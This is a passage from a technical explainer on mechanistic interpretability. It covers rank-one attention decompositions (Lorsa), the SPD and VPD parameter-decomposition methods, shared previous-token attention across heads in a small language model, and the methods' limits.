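An induction head that copies any token does one job using many directions. Because Lorsa constrains each head's OV circuit to rank one, it has to split this job into separate heads for "you", last names, abbreviations and so on. Finding many rank-one units is therefore weak evidence that the original head had many separate functions.

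### More rank-one pieces than the rank

Parameter decomposition starts from the original weights instead of training a replacement layer. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

W ≈ Σ_c w_c r_cᵀ

where r_c is the direction a piece reads and w_c the direction it writes. The pieces need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix's rank. In the example with three directions in a plane, this allows one piece for each.

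Infinitely many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so the training objective has to choose between them. The method, SPD, trains small networks to estimate how necessary each piece is for a given input, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the piece by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) ρ_c

where ρ_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A necessary piece, with g_c = 1, always stays at full strength. An unnecessary one, with g_c = 0, can have any strength from zero to full. The objective penalises three things: a difference between the sum of the pieces and the original matrix, a difference between the model's outputs with and without the random changes, and large values of g_c.

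The random strengths prevent two pieces that cancel each other from being wrongly treated as unnecessary. The model gives the same output when both are missing but not when only one is, so a method that always removed every unnecessary piece completely would make this mistake. Random strengths also rule out a set of pieces that memorises one answer per training text, because pieces made for other texts would interfere.

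SPD recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including some with more features than dimensions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The new method, VPD, also searches for the strengths that damage the output most, within the range that g_c allows. This is a harder test than using random strengths, which may miss a harmful combination.

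VPD also penalises pieces that are needed often. A piece needed on n tokens in a batch adds about n log₂(1 + n) to the penalty. One piece needed on 1,000 tokens adds about 9,970, while two pieces, each needed on a different 500 of those tokens, add about 8,970 in total. Splitting a piece that serves two purposes on different tokens therefore lowers the penalty.

The final decomposition has about 10,000 active pieces in 24 weight matrices, and on average the model needs 205 of them at each position. In the second attention layer, which the researchers call layer 1, the query matrix for all six heads has only 15 active pieces and the key matrix has 48. The value and output matrices have 226 and 97. If the inactive pieces can be ignored, no head in this layer has a QK matrix with an effective rank above 15, although d_head is 128.

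### Previous-token attention across several heads

Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the query weights of all six heads as one matrix, and do the same for the key weights. Most query and key pieces in layer 1 have nonzero weights in every head. The researchers treat this as only weak evidence that the heads share a mechanism, because the method does not confine each piece to one head. They therefore test a specific behaviour.

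Head 1 in this layer puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads also attend there. The largest query piece and the largest key piece are both necessary on over 96 per cent of tokens. If they read directions u and v, and write a_h and b_h in head h, then before the usual division by √d_head they contribute

(a_hᵀ R_Δ b_h)(u·x_i)(v·x_j)

to the score at offset Δ. This is the rank-one form for a head with rotary encoding. Because both pieces are needed almost everywhere, they appear to depend little on which tokens are present, and the rotation R_Δ makes their contribution strongest for nearby tokens. The directions u and v are the same in every head, while a_h and b_h differ.

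Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect on average attention. Removing only this query–key pair's contribution also eliminated the attention to recent tokens, so the effect does not come from the query piece's interactions with other keys.

The heads may share this attention behaviour to move different information. Their OV matrices read from parts of the residual stream that overlap about as much as random parts would, or slightly less. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest several heads can together move more information than one head could, though they describe the evidence as weak.

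A head's QK matrix can be one part of a larger mechanism, so replacing or removing it alone may have little effect because the other heads still do the same thing. If a head passes the spectral test, it is worth stacking its QK matrix with those of the other heads in its layer to see whether they share a key direction and, if they do, removing that direction from all of them at once.

The same model shows how one head can contain parts of several mechanisms. Head 1 also attends to punctuation, line breaks and other boundaries in the text, using the same query piece with a different key piece. The two pairs together give

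u (f₁(Δ) v₁ + f₂(Δ) v₂)ᵀ

where f₁ is large for nearby tokens and f₂ for more distant ones. This matrix is rank one at every offset, even though the head has two behaviours, and only comparing the key direction across offsets would reveal the second. When the behaviours use different query pieces as well, the rank rises. A third behaviour in this layer connects forms of "to be" with an earlier "it" or "there", mainly in head 3, through its own query piece and two key pieces. A head that contains this mechanism and the boundary mechanism has at least two query directions, and its rank says nothing about which pieces belong together.

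### Limits of parameter decomposition

A rank-one piece can combine unrelated mechanisms. If two mechanisms write the same direction w but read different directions r₁ and r₂, their sum is w(r₁ + r₂)ᵀ, which still has rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their pieces, which seemed to do one thing when the reading was strongly positive and something unrelated when it was strongly negative. The penalty on frequent use makes such combinations less likely but does not always prevent them. A rank-one head could also combine two mechanisms this way, so strongly negative readings need their own label.

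The decomposition also performs worse than the original model. Keeping only the pieces marked as necessary raises the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, which is about the loss the model had reached after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues note that replacing just one layer of GPT-4 with a large sparse autoencoder gave a similar figure of 10 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two models differ greatly in size and training.

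A more serious problem is that supposedly unnecessary pieces can still matter. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the original's is 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most harmful strengths, and 40 after 320 steps. The researchers argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement, because a determined search can combine tiny, irrelevant effects into a large one. They also say that their decomposition should be more robust than it is, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

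They also caution that VPD's objective is to find a short description of the weights a model uses, which is not the same as a short description of what it computes. A separate step groups pieces into larger mechanisms, but only if they are active at the same position, so it can miss an attention mechanism whose query and key pieces act on different tokens.

When researchers raised the number of pieces available to VPD from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, which learn from activations and replace feed-forward layers with many simple units, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. This suggests that VPD's pieces depend less on how many the researcher allows, but so far the evidence comes from small models. To describe a particular head in a large language model, a researcher will usually have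 to start with the SVD.
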